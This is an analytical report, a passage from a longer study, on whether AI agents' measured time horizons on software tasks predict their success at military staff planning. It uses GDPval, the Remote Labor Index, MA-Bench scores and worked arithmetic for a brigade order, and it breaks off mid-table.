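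An analyst can find the agent's success rate only by testing it on determinations. If it got 300 in a row right, the analyst could be about 95% confident that its true rate was above 99%. Confirming 99.9% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 correct in a row, all marked by graders who make fewer mistakes than the agent.

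## How far results on software tasks apply to staff work

Placing a brigade order on METR's curve requires assuming that staff tasks which take people longer are also harder for agents, and that an agent's time horizon for staff work is about as long as its time horizon for software. The first assumption holds in some kinds of work but not in others, and the second can be wrong by a factor of 50.

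### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) covers nine existing benchmarks in fields from contest mathematics to video understanding. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people. It then fitted the same logistic curve as in its software work, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

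Where a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope β. Where a benchmark had only an overall percentage, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its suite, and solved for the horizon that would produce that percentage. This slope is on the base-2 scale, so it is almost the same as the 0.59 calculated for Claude Mythos Preview. On METR's suite, the shortcut gives horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method.

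METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.8 at a slope of 0.59. With the 0.25 slope, the 80% horizon would be about 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a small error in a score would greatly change either horizon.

Time horizons mean very little for video understanding. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more reasoning steps than one about a short video. The same is probably true of some staff work. A human planner needs longer to find the brigade's tasks in a 200-page division order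 than in a 40-page one, but an agent that reads both in a minute may find them about equally hard.

The relationship between task length and success can also fail within software work. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found that a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

In the fields where the method worked, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on mathematics contests, science questions and programming, similar to the figure of about 100 minutes on METR's own suite at the time. On visual computer use, where an agent operates software through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter and growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.

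The visual figure is the least certain in the study. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main benchmark of this kind, so it assumed the slope and took the human times from the length of recorded demonstrations. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better tools might fix. Inaccurate clicks are a weaker explanation for failures on WebArena, the other benchmark, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text.

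### Maps and overlays

An overlay is a layer of graphics, such as boundaries, routes and objectives, that fits over a map. Brigade staffs read and draw overlays in nearly every planning step, so it matters a great deal whether AI performance on this work is closer to its performance on mathematics or on visual computer use.

How far software results apply to map work depends partly on the file format. If the division sends its boundary as a list of coordinates, an agent can calculate whether a battalion's route crosses it. If the division sends a picture of the map, the agent has to see that the line runs along the wrong bank of the river. An estimate should therefore state the form in which the agent receives its maps, since the same substep could resemble software work or staff work depending on that form.

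Dividing the 16-hour horizon from the previous section by a discount of 40 to 100 gives a horizon of about 10 to 24 minutes. If the slope of the curve stays the same, the chance of completing a one-hour piece of map work falls from 91% to between 18% and 32%.

The gap has probably narrowed since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right spot on a screen, up from 76.9% for the company's previous model. Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but that benchmark gives partial credit and uses different tasks from the one METR used, so the score doesn't translate into a horizon. Clicking the right button is also a much narrower skill than judging whether a slope will stop tanks. The factor of 40 to 100 is best treated as a past measurement of how far one field lagged another, and as a reason to test map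 work separately.

### Professional documents and freelance projects

Two benchmarks come closer to staff work than METR's suite does, because they use human judges and record the hours a professional needed for each task.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built from their own work. In one, a supervisor at an investigation firm compiles a report from the notes of two field investigators, which is similar to what an intelligence section does. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's product with a human's without being told which is which, and spend over an hour on each comparison.

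*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the original.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | about 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
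| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best score found for 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Success as human time rises | falls | flat or slightly rising |

Each score is the share of tasks on which the model's work was at least as good as the professional's. The 2026 GDPval figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, so OpenAI is reporting its own model's result on a benchmark it built. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra omit GDPval. The newer Remote Labor Index figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the result to July, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give 16.1% for the top score, which differs from the Center's figure by less than one project in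 240.

GPT-5.5 appears in both columns, which allows a rough test of whether a horizon carries over from one kind of work to another. If an analyst treats each score as the success rate at the average task length and applies the slope of 0.59, GPT-5.5's 50% horizon is about 54 hours on GDPval and about 70 minutes on the Remote Labor Index, or 28 minutes using the median length. The horizons on the two benchmarks differ by a factor of more than 45, even though the pass mark is nominally the same.

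Neither number deserves much trust by itself. Winning or tying against one professional is not the same as meeting a fixed standard, because good professionals would also lose to each other much of the time. A loss also doesn't always mean the work failed. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine the products on which GPT-5 lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic.

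The Remote Labor Index number has a worse problem, because success on it doesn't decline as tasks take people longer. The Center for AI Safety considered a time-horizon analysis and rejected it for this reason. Its examples are music transcription, which is quick for a skilled person but beyond current models, and digital art, which takes a person hours and a model minutes. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an Epoch AI report, says the long multimedia projects seem to take people so long mainly because they contain many fiddly details.

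A brigade order includes both kinds of work. Writing the sustainment annex or the mission statement resembles the tasks in GDPval, where win rates are highest on tasks under two hours and decline steadily with length. Drawing the course of action sketches and keeping all the products consistent are more like the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Evaluators found inconsistencies in 14.8% of the agents' 2025 projects there, such as a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The equivalent in an order would be a boundary that follows one road in the overlay and another in the text.

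Newer scores on long professional workflows fall between the two benchmarks. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard of 122 tasks with verifiable outcomes, the best models pass 41% to 46%. GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% and has a score of 73.1%. If the score gives credit for partly correct work, as the gap suggests, the pass rate is the right measure for an order, because a battalion can't execute only the correct parts of a plan.

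### Which way each difference moves the estimate

A program can check most of METR's tasks, but an officer has to judge whether an order is good. This difference should lower the estimate for staff work. As METR has pointed out, developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so models have had far more practice at such tasks than at work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

Counting correct determinations doesn't fully solve this. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists and found that a product could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they switched to judging each project as a whole. Similarly, a mission statement can include the who, what, when, where and why and still give the battalion the wrong task.

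Expert graders also disagree. On GDPval, two experts preferred the same product 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls high scores down and low scores up, which makes the curve look flatter than it is. Remote Labor Index evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the products they saw were plain failures, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as agents improve.

Using a language model as the judge biases scores in the agent's favor. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge until it matched human scores on older models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge ranked the models well, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file could see that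 the 3D model was crude. Letting software grade the overlays in a staff trial risks the same mistake.

METR's tasks come with everything needed to solve them, while much of what a brigade's planners know is unwritten. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a mild version of this lack of context by cutting their task instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

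Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks in which the agent has to search folders full of irrelevant files. In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks and 30% on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks. Some of the gap comes from the design of APEX-Agents, since its developers deliberately made the tasks harder for models and grade them against a rubric. Still, if one curve related task length to success on both benchmarks, scores would be higher on the shorter tasks.

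Missing context lowers an agent's chance of success and lengthens the time a newcomer would need. If an analyst has already raised the single-person time to account for a planner who doesn't know the brigade, that time includes part of the effect. Applying a full discount to the horizon as well would count that part twice.

**Teamwork.** GDPval and METR's suite leave out work that depends on communication, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need a team or a client's participation. Whether this should lower or raise the estimate depends on what the agent replaces. If it takes one officer's place, it has to ask the fires section for range limits and notice when the supply officer has changed the plan. None of these benchmarks measures that, so the estimate should go down. If it writes the whole order, it avoids the handoffs in which staffs lose information, so the estimate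 could go up.

**Inputs.** GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent a reviewed brief with the necessary information, but battlefield reports conflict. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes a drone feed that shows four vehicles, a patrol that reports a small convoy, and an intercepted fuel request that matches neither. She thinks a language-model agent could reason that the discrepancy is itself tactically significant, where older systems would average the reports or discard one. Her paper makes an ethical argument and contains no measurements, so it is evidence that the task exists but doesn't show that agents do it well.

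Contradictory inputs probably lower the estimate, by an unknown amount. They also take people time to resolve, so here too there is a risk of counting the effect twice. A trial could measure the effect by giving the agent the same planning problem twice, once with consistent reports and once with two that disagree.

### Military trials and the speed of a draft

Direct tests on military planning would make most of this extrapolation from software tasks unnecessary, but few are public. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) attributes this to secrecy and describes published evaluations of systems that automate all of course of action planning as limited. The paper proposes a design for such a system but gives no timed comparison with a human staff.

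In the best-known early example, COA-GPT (2024), researchers at the US Army's laboratory used language models to propose courses of action for a simulated battle within seconds. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest. In the US Air Force's 2025 experiments with human-machine teams, software again offered options within seconds where people took minutes, but some of the options were unworkable. The problems were short battle-management decisions, such as what to send against a threat, that would each take a person minutes, whereas an order takes days of work.

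Results of this kind don't give a task horizon, because the formula doesn't include the agent's speed. To allow a conversion, a trial would have to report the share of products that officers accepted without knowing who wrote them, on planning tasks of several lengths. Kott and colleagues had officers grade plans blind, but the program they tested predates language models. MA-Bench, the closest recent test of staff products, grades joint mission analysis and is covered in the next section.

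GDPval shows how little raw speed is worth. Its tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and GPT-5 produced a draft about 90 times faster, in four or five minutes. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review a draft, and GPT-5's work beat the professional's only 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time if the expert reviews one draft and does the whole job himself when the draft isn't good enough:

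drafting time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

With these figures, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is 11% less than the expert takes working alone, even though the model produces a draft 90 times as fast as the expert. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the average falls to about 290 minutes, which is 1.4 times as fast as working alone.

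OpenAI's older GPT-4o drafted 327 times faster than a professional, but its work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so using it made the job slower than doing it by hand. Ranking the four OpenAI models in the comparison by drafting speed gives the exact reverse of their ranking by quality.

The formula also gives the minimum success rate needed to save time. With one draft, the win rate has to exceed the drafting and review time divided by the human time, which on GDPval is 113.5/404, or 28%. If a brigade staff needs four hours to review an annex it could write in eight, more than half the drafts have to be good enough. The calculation leaves out the harm from errors that get past the reviewer, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, and in a military order that harm can be the largest factor.

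### Discount, range or refusal

A domain discount divides the software horizon by a fixed factor before the analyst reads the curve. The calculation below uses the 16-hour horizon and the slope of 0.59.

| Discount | 50% horizon | One-hour piece | Eight-hour piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 h | 91% | 64% |
| 2 | 8 h | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 h | 60% | 20% |
| 50 | 19 min | 28% | 6% |

A discount puts the assumption in one visible number that a critic can replace. It is also easy to update if both horizons grow at the same rate. If they double every four months, a discount of 10 amounts to a lag of about 13 months. But growth rates vary widely between fields. In METR's study, horizons doubled about every 3 months on a mathematics contest and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. METR also doesn't know whether benchmarks and real work differ by a constant factor or in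 growth rate. If they differ in growth rate, the lag would keep changing.

Choosing the discount factor is harder. Results in mathematics would justify no discount, Naam's comparison with OpenAI's research tasks gives a factor of 33, and visual computer use gave 40 to 100. None of these fields is staff work, so a factor of 10 for orders would be a guess from the middle of this range. A discount also doesn't change the slope, but the Remote Labor Index shows that the slope is close to zero in some work.

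A range at least makes this uncertainty visible. For an eight-hour piece of mostly written staff work, an analyst might use the undiscounted curve as the upper bound and a discount of 10 as the lower bound, which gives 20% to 64%. The undiscounted curve is a reasonable upper bound because most of the differences above lower the estimate, and GDPval's high scores measure preference, not fitness for use. The range is too wide to be of much use to a commander, but whoever commissions the estimate can see from its width that a small trial would be more useful than further calculation. Publishing ranges also lets two analysts see whether they really disagree.

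The third choice is to wait to convert until there are graded results on staff tasks. METR's exclusion rule offers a way to decide when there are enough. Suppose officers grade an agent on many staff tasks, and it succeeds on 80% of those that take a person an hour. A slope of 0.59 predicts success on about 41% of the eight-hour tasks, and a slope of 0.25 predicts about 65%. If the agent's measured success rate on the eight-hour tasks is 65% or higher, human time is too weak a predictor for a horizon to mean much, and the analyst should report the success rate instead, as the Center for AI Safety does.

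If a report refuses to give an estimate, people who have to decide about such tools will use one anyway, perhaps the raw software horizon with no discount. For written work that takes a few hours, a range is better than that. The case for refusing is stronger for work from map images, because the only published discount dates from early 2025, rests on a single assumed slope, and comes from tasks that involve clicking through software.

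## Joint planning, and a measured test of its mission analysis

The best available check on the conversion is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI in which models write the mission analysis for a joint headquarters. The joint planning process (JPP) follows the same outline as the MDMP, but a joint plan usually takes much more work, and its deadlines vary far more.

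### How joint planning differs from the MDMP

Joint Publication (JP) 5-0, *Joint Planning*, sets out the process, and MA-Bench grades against its December 2020 edition. Outsiders can't easily check whether a newer edition exists, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's public *Joint Doctrine Home* page doesn't show JP 5-0, and viewing the full list of publications requires a government access card. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) is the newest edition of the handbook cited earlier for the seven steps. It is a primer that defers to doctrine, written for combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function, and for the joint forces directly below them.

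For an estimate, the differences that matter are what starts the planning, who approves it, what it produces and how long it takes.

| | Brigade using the MDMP | Joint headquarters using the JPP |
|---|---|---|
| What starts planning | An order from the division | Direction from national leaders, or an emerging crisis |
| Who approves the choice | The brigade commander | The joint commander, with review by the Secretary of Defense for major plans |
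| Final product | An operation order | An operation order in a crisis, otherwise a campaign plan or a standing plan for a possible war |
| Elapsed time | Hours to a few days | Days in a crisis, months or longer for a standing plan |

Joint plans can also require very different amounts of work, because joint doctrine defines four levels of detail for them. A commander's estimate sets out possible courses of action. A base plan describes one concept and the main forces, usually without annexes. A concept plan adds some annexes, and an operation plan has all the necessary annexes and a schedule for moving the forces to the theater.

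The one-third/two-thirds rule works only when the operation has a start time. A joint staff with six days' notice of a crisis could use two days to plan and leave four to its subordinates. A standing plan for a war that may never happen has no start time, so the analyst has to get the planning time from the staff's own schedule, much of which may be spent waiting for reviews, allies and other headquarters.

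### Why a plan of several months doesn't fit on the curve

Six months of full-time work by one planner is about 1,000 hours. The example curve from an earlier section, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, gives a 3% chance of success at that length. If the true horizon were 32 hours, which is within the uncertainty of METR's measurement, the same method would give 11%. The half-life model, with a 16-hour horizon, gives less than one chance in a quintillion. The longest task in METR's 2025 suite took people about 30 hours, so all three figures are extrapolations to work more than thirty times longer and depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

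A better curve would need timed human attempts, which would be very expensive. Twenty-five planners working 1,000 hours each would spend 25,000 hours, about ten times the human time behind METR's 2025 paper. METR's newer, much longer tasks wouldn't show how task length affects success in military planning.

A six-month plan also differs from the single, fixed problems METR uses. The intelligence changes while the staff is working, senior leaders redirect the plan after each review, and most standing plans are never tested in war. Two good staffs could produce very different plans, and nobody could say which had succeeded. An analyst can more usefully measure one product that a staff finishes in days and graders can check, such as the mission analysis brief.

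### What MA-Bench asks a model to do

Each of the ten scenarios is a fictional crisis with real countries and geography. The model receives a packet of ten to twelve documents like those a planning staff would get, including the initiating order, an intelligence summary, a country study, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The packets run from 36,000 to 243,000 characters, or very roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words. Part of the test is recognizing that some reports are unconfirmed and that some figures from different sources don't agree.

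In the Gulf Guardian scenario, the US President declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians after Russia and China veto a United Nations resolution. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change, for use only if national leaders decide on it. A good brief requires the staff to recognize that planning for regime change could discredit the mission to protect civilians, and that the commander must keep the two apart.

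The model gets the whole packet in one prompt and has to write a brief with twelve sections, from the higher headquarters' mission to proposed objectives. The prompt allows up to 3,000 words, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say is about the length of a staff's own brief. Anything over the limit is not graded.

Experts wrote between 74 and 170 pass/fail items for each scenario, 1,257 in all. Each item covers one claim, and a grader can decide it from the brief alone, so the items are determinations in the sense used earlier and easily meet the requirement that a step be checkable. They fall into three tiers:

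- Tier 1 (400 items): one document states the answer, such as that the President has declared the no-fly zone.
- Tier 2 (406 items): the model has to combine several facts.
- Tier 3 (451 items): no document gives the answer, and the model has to infer it. The conflict between protecting civilians and planning regime change is an example.

The briefs average 126 items each, for a single step of the joint process. That is slightly more than the 117 determinations counted earlier across six products of a brigade order.

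### How the score works

Of the 1,257 items, 1,100 are things a good brief should contain. The other 157 name specific mistakes, such as treating a moderate-confidence judgment about who carried out an attack as a confirmed fact. Every item has a weight:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Critically important requirement | +9 |
| Important requirement | +5 |
| Slightly important requirement | +2 |
| Detrimental mistake | −5 |
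| Critically detrimental mistake | −9 |

The weighted score is

S = (weights of requirements met − weights of mistakes made) / (weights of all requirements)

where the weights of mistakes enter as positive numbers. Suppose a tiny rubric has three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2, and one mistake worth 9. A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44. The score can fall below zero.

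Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report the unweighted share of items right, which is the source of the headline 62%. This share counts every avoided mistake as a right answer, so a blank page would get about 12% of the items right, with a weighted score of zero. The best model met 59% of the actual requirements, which better measures how much of the analysis it produced.

### What the models got right

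The benchmark covers twenty models, each with at least three briefs per scenario. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Items right | Weighted score | Mistakes per brief (critical ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.8% | 0.574 | 3.5 (1.8) |
| Grok 4.6 | 58.3% | 0.540 | 4.1 (2.0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.2% | 0.514 | 4.0 (2.1) |
| GLM-5.3 | 55.6% | 0.505 | 3.4 (1.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.4% | 0.485 | 3.1 (1.4) |
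| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 0.428 | 4.9 (2.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.8% | 0.302 | 4.5 (2.1) |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.08 on either side of each score, so the test can separate the top of the table from the bottom but not adjacent models. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but covered less than four other models did. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower because its content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs, all on two scenarios, and the benchmark graded the incomplete briefs. A success rate measured on software doesn't reveal this problem, so anyone planning to use a model for staff work should find out how often it declines.

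The results by tier and by step pool sixteen of the models and count only the requirements, so they are lower than the best model's figures. Models met 58% of the requirements that one document stated, 49% of those that combined several facts and 33% of those they had to infer. Every model's scores fell in that order. A test of stated facts alone would therefore overstate a model's chances on the judgments, as would the transcription tests described earlier.

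| Section of the brief | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Restated mission | 55% |
| Known facts | 49% |
| Operational environment and threat | 48% |
| Risk | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Specified, implied and essential tasks | 42% |
| Force and resource analysis | 41% |
| Objectives and evaluation criteria | 39% |
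| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Commander's critical information requirements | 31% |

The strongest sections mostly restate what the documents say, while the weakest require the model to work out which decisions the commander will face and what he will need to know before making them. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 asked whether a carrier group would be available but not whether the follow-on plans would be ready, and it didn't connect the question to the recommendation the commander would have to make.

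About 60% of the failures were omissions, and under 2% were wrong or unsupported statements. These shares are approximate because they come from a keyword search of the judge's explanations, which left 28% of the failures unclassified. Omissions can be hard to see. In another example, a paragraph in the packet names seven governments that have offered help. Claude Opus 5's brief cites that paragraph three times but describes them only as "willing regional partners", so a reviewer who checked the citations would find nothing wrong.

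This affects how much checking time an order needs. A checker can look for errors by reading the draft and following up whatever seems odd, but looking for omissions requires knowing what should be there, which means reading the packet and redoing part of the analysis. The 11 hours of checking time in the running case are therefore less effective for finding omissions than for finding errors.

The models left out some of the missing material for lack of space. Without the word limit, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved into first place with 0.699. The order of the models otherwise changed little, and scores on information requirements and decision points were also low in briefs that never reached the limit. More reasoning effort made almost no difference, and no model's score moved by more than 0.08 between the low and high settings.

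### How far to trust the judge

A language model, GPT-5.6, graded every brief against the rubric without seeing the packet. To check its grading, four planners with joint military education each made 190 of the same item verdicts. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The planners' kappa was 0.42, which is only moderate, and they split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts. Adding the model as a fifth grader moved kappa to 0.41, so it agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with each other.

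When the planners had a majority verdict, the judge matched it 78% of the time. On the requirements alone, the planners marked about 60% as failed and the judge about 58%, so the judge wasn't noticeably lenient overall. These figures may make the judge look slightly better than it is, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same 190 verdicts to choose the judge and its prompt. On the 137 verdicts whose wording didn't change afterwards, the judge's kappa against the majority was 0.51 instead of 0.54.

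The number of mistakes per brief is less reliable than the share of requirements met. On critically detrimental items, the judge's kappa against the planners was only 0.21. A "pass" on these items means that the mistake is present, which seems to have confused graders, and thirteen of the items needed rewording before the main test.

Two other models regraded briefs, and both kept nearly the same ranking but gave higher scores. Claude Opus 5 raised scores the most, by about 0.09 on average for the same briefs. The difference doesn't affect comparisons between models, but it would matter when deciding whether a particular brief is good enough.

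### Testing the conversion against the result

To place one of these briefs on the example curve, an analyst needs to know how long one person would take to write it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that a planning team needs a week or more to write a brief, but they give this as their reason for not having planners write any, and they didn't time anyone. If the analyst treats the figure as one person's 40-hour week, the earlier readings for that length apply, 32% on the logistic curve and 18% under the half-life model.

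Forty hours is probably the low end. Five planners working a full week would put in 200 human-hours, and even if a quarter of that went to meetings, one person would need well over 40 hours to do the work. At 200 hours, the logistic curve gives 11%.

The best model got 62% of items right, but the gap between that score and the software curve's 18% to 32% doesn't show that software curves underrate models on staff work. The benchmark score is the average share of items that a brief gets right, while the curve gives the chance that a whole attempt succeeds. A student who answers 62% of the questions correctly on every exam passes all of them if the pass mark is 60% and none if it is 65%.

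If every item had to be right, a brief with 126 items, each right 62% of the time independently, would almost never pass. The same would be true if only the critically important requirements had to be right. Each scenario has about 48 of these, and the models missed 43% of them, or about 21 per brief on average. The rubric defines them as items whose absence breaks the analysis, so if that definition is taken literally, no model came close to an acceptable brief. But nobody knows how many of the 48 a competent staff would miss in a week.

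Each pass mark between these extremes gives a different success rate. The interval around Muse Spark 1.3's weighted score implies that its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12 across scenarios. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would pass roughly the following shares of scenarios.

| Pass mark (weighted score) | Share passed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 41% |
| 0.7 | 15% |
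| 0.8 | 3% |

The curve's estimate of 18% to 32% would match the benchmark if the pass mark were between about 0.63 and 0.68, but no one has argued for a mark in that range or any other. Other pass marks would match a conversion that gave 5% or 80%, so the benchmark can't confirm or refute the estimate unless someone fixes a pass mark in advance.

Graders also disagree, which adds to the problem. Over 126 items, random differences between planners mostly cancel out, so a brief's total is more dependable than any one verdict. But a grader who is consistently stricter or more lenient still changes the result. If Claude Opus 5 had been the judge and added its usual 0.09, about 70% of Muse Spark's scenarios would have passed at a mark of 0.6, instead of 41%.

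The example curve is also for Claude Mythos Preview, which isn't among the twenty models. METR's agents can use tools, check their work and try again, while the models in MA-Bench wrote each brief in one go from a single prompt. The benchmark's rules allow a multi-step system, and one that compared its draft with the packet before submitting might well fill in some of the omissions.

### What a human baseline and a pass mark would add

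Scoring human-written briefs would show what a good score is. The best model's 59% would be close to the level of experienced teams if they met 65% of the requirements under the same word limit, but far behind if they met 90%. A human score well below 100% is plausible, given the earlier finding that staffs shared as little as 17% of the significant information.

Human briefs would also test the rubric. Its writers could consult documents that the models never saw, such as the component orders that follow from a finished mission analysis. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had planners review every item, but some items may still depend on knowledge that the packet doesn't supply. If no human team met a requirement, a model's failure to meet it would be weak evidence about the model's ability.

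The planners' hours would be as valuable as their scores. The longest packet is almost seven times as long as the shortest but has 163 items, compared with 130, so it's unclear whether "a week" describes both. A baseline with three planners working alone on each scenario for 40 hours apiece would take 1,200 hours, about half of what METR's 2025 paper required. Replacing each planner with a team of five would raise that to 6,000. The planners would have to work from the same packets under the same word limit.

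A pass mark would turn the scores into the success rate that the conversion needs. The simplest way to set one is to ask planners who have read the packet whether they would start developing courses of action from a given brief, and find the score at which about half of them say yes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues call for an overall rating of this kind, to show that a higher score means a better mission analysis. The planners should rate the human briefs in the same session, without knowing which briefs were written by humans.

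They might also decide that certain mistakes make a brief unacceptable whatever its score. If any critically detrimental mistake failed a brief, and these mistakes occurred independently across the seven or eight chances to make one in each scenario, about 13% of Muse Spark's briefs and 21% of GPT-6 Astra's would pass. That would reverse the order of the two models. The result would also depend on the items that graders agree on least, so those mistakes would need clearer definitions before anyone relied on the rule.

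Even then, ten briefs of about a week each would give only one point on a curve of success against human time. To estimate a slope, the planners could record their time on each of the twelve sections, and graders could set a pass mark for each. A mission statement might take an hour and a full threat analysis two days, and that range would show whether success on staff work falls as human time increases.

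## A worked conversion of a brigade order

No study has timed planners on military orders of several lengths and graded the results, so an estimate for the brigade has to use METR's software curve. For the brigade with 48 hours' notice, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would produce a sound order in roughly 1% to 27% of attempts. That range doesn't yet account for the difference between staff work and software.

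### The inputs and the arithmetic

The agent produces one operation order that covers all seven steps of the military decision-making process, and nobody corrects its work along the way.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time from receiving the mission to the attack | 48 h | Assumption |
| Brigade's share of that time | one third | Doctrine |
| Steps | 7 | Doctrine |
| Hours for each step, in order | 1, 5, 3, 3, 1, 0.5, 2.5 | Assumption |
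| People who plan | 15 | Assumption |
| Share of their time spent on the plan | 60% | Assumption |
| Briefings that all 15 attend | 3 h | Assumption |
| 50% horizon | 16 h, possibly more | Measurement |
| 80% horizon | 3.1 h | Measurement |
| Shape of the curve | logistic | Assumption |
| Discount for staff work | none at first, then 10 | Assumption |

Seven of the eleven inputs are assumptions. The calculation takes five steps:

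1. Planning time is 48/3, or 16 hours.
2. Human-hours are 15 × 16 × 0.6, or 144.
3. Single-person time replaces the 45 human-hours of shared briefings with 3, which leaves 102 hours.
4. The two horizons give the exponent of the curve, k = ln 4 / ln(16/3.1), or 0.845.
5. The odds of success on a task of t hours are (16/t)^k, and the chance of success is odds/(1 + odds).

For 102 hours the odds are 0.209, so the chance of success is 0.209/1.209, or 17%. This is the same logistic curve as before, rewritten to fit into one spreadsheet cell.

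### Four readings of one order

The answer depends heavily on which hours the analyst enters and whether the order counts as one task or seven.

| How the analyst counts the order | Hours | Logistic curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, planning time | 16 | 50% | 50% |
| Seven tasks in a row, planning time | 16 | 31% | 50% |
| One task, single-person time | 102 | 17% | 1.2% |
| One task, human-hours | 144 | 14% | 0.2% |

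Only the third row fits METR's scale. The first two rows would be right only if a single planner could do all the work in the 16 hours. The fourth counts each briefing once for every person in the room.

The 102 hours can also be split into seven tasks. The table below does this in the same proportions as the planning time.

| Step | Planning time | Chance of success | Single-person time | Chance of success |
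|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | 1 h | 91% | 6.4 h | 69% |
| Mission analysis | 5 h | 73% | 31.9 h | 36% |
| Course of action development | 3 h | 80% | 19.1 h | 46% |
| Course of action analysis | 3 h | 80% | 19.1 h | 46% |
| Course of action comparison | 1 h | 91% | 6.4 h | 69% |
| Course of action approval | 0.5 h | 95% | 3.2 h | 80% |
| Orders production | 2.5 h | 83% | 15.9 h | 50% |
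| All seven | 16 h | 31% | 102 h | 1.4% |

The 17% would be right if the same things made every part of the order easy or hard for the agent, and the 1.4% would be right if the difficulties of the seven parts were unrelated. A real order is in between, so the result at this point is a range of about 1% to 17%. The half-life model's 1.2% is near the bottom of that range only because of the numbers chosen.

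The assumed hours for each step matter much less. The first two steps get six hours here, while the generic timetable in the U.S. Army guide allots 4.8 hours to mission analysis and none to receipt of mission. Using the guide's four blocks instead of the seven steps changes the 31% to 34%. Seven equal steps would give 29%, the lowest result possible on this curve when 16 hours are divided into seven pieces. An analyst defending an estimate should therefore spend much more effort on the number of pieces than on the split.

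### Using a newer horizon

Since METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, the 16-hour figure no longer describes the best agents. To redo the calculation, an analyst needs the 50% and 80% horizons of the same agent from the same fit, and only steps 4 and 5 change. They can check how METR set the lengths of its longest tasks in the update's appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining.

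If both horizons grow by the same factor, the exponent stays at 0.845 and the reading for the 102-hour order rises as follows.

| 50% horizon | Chance of success on 102 hours |
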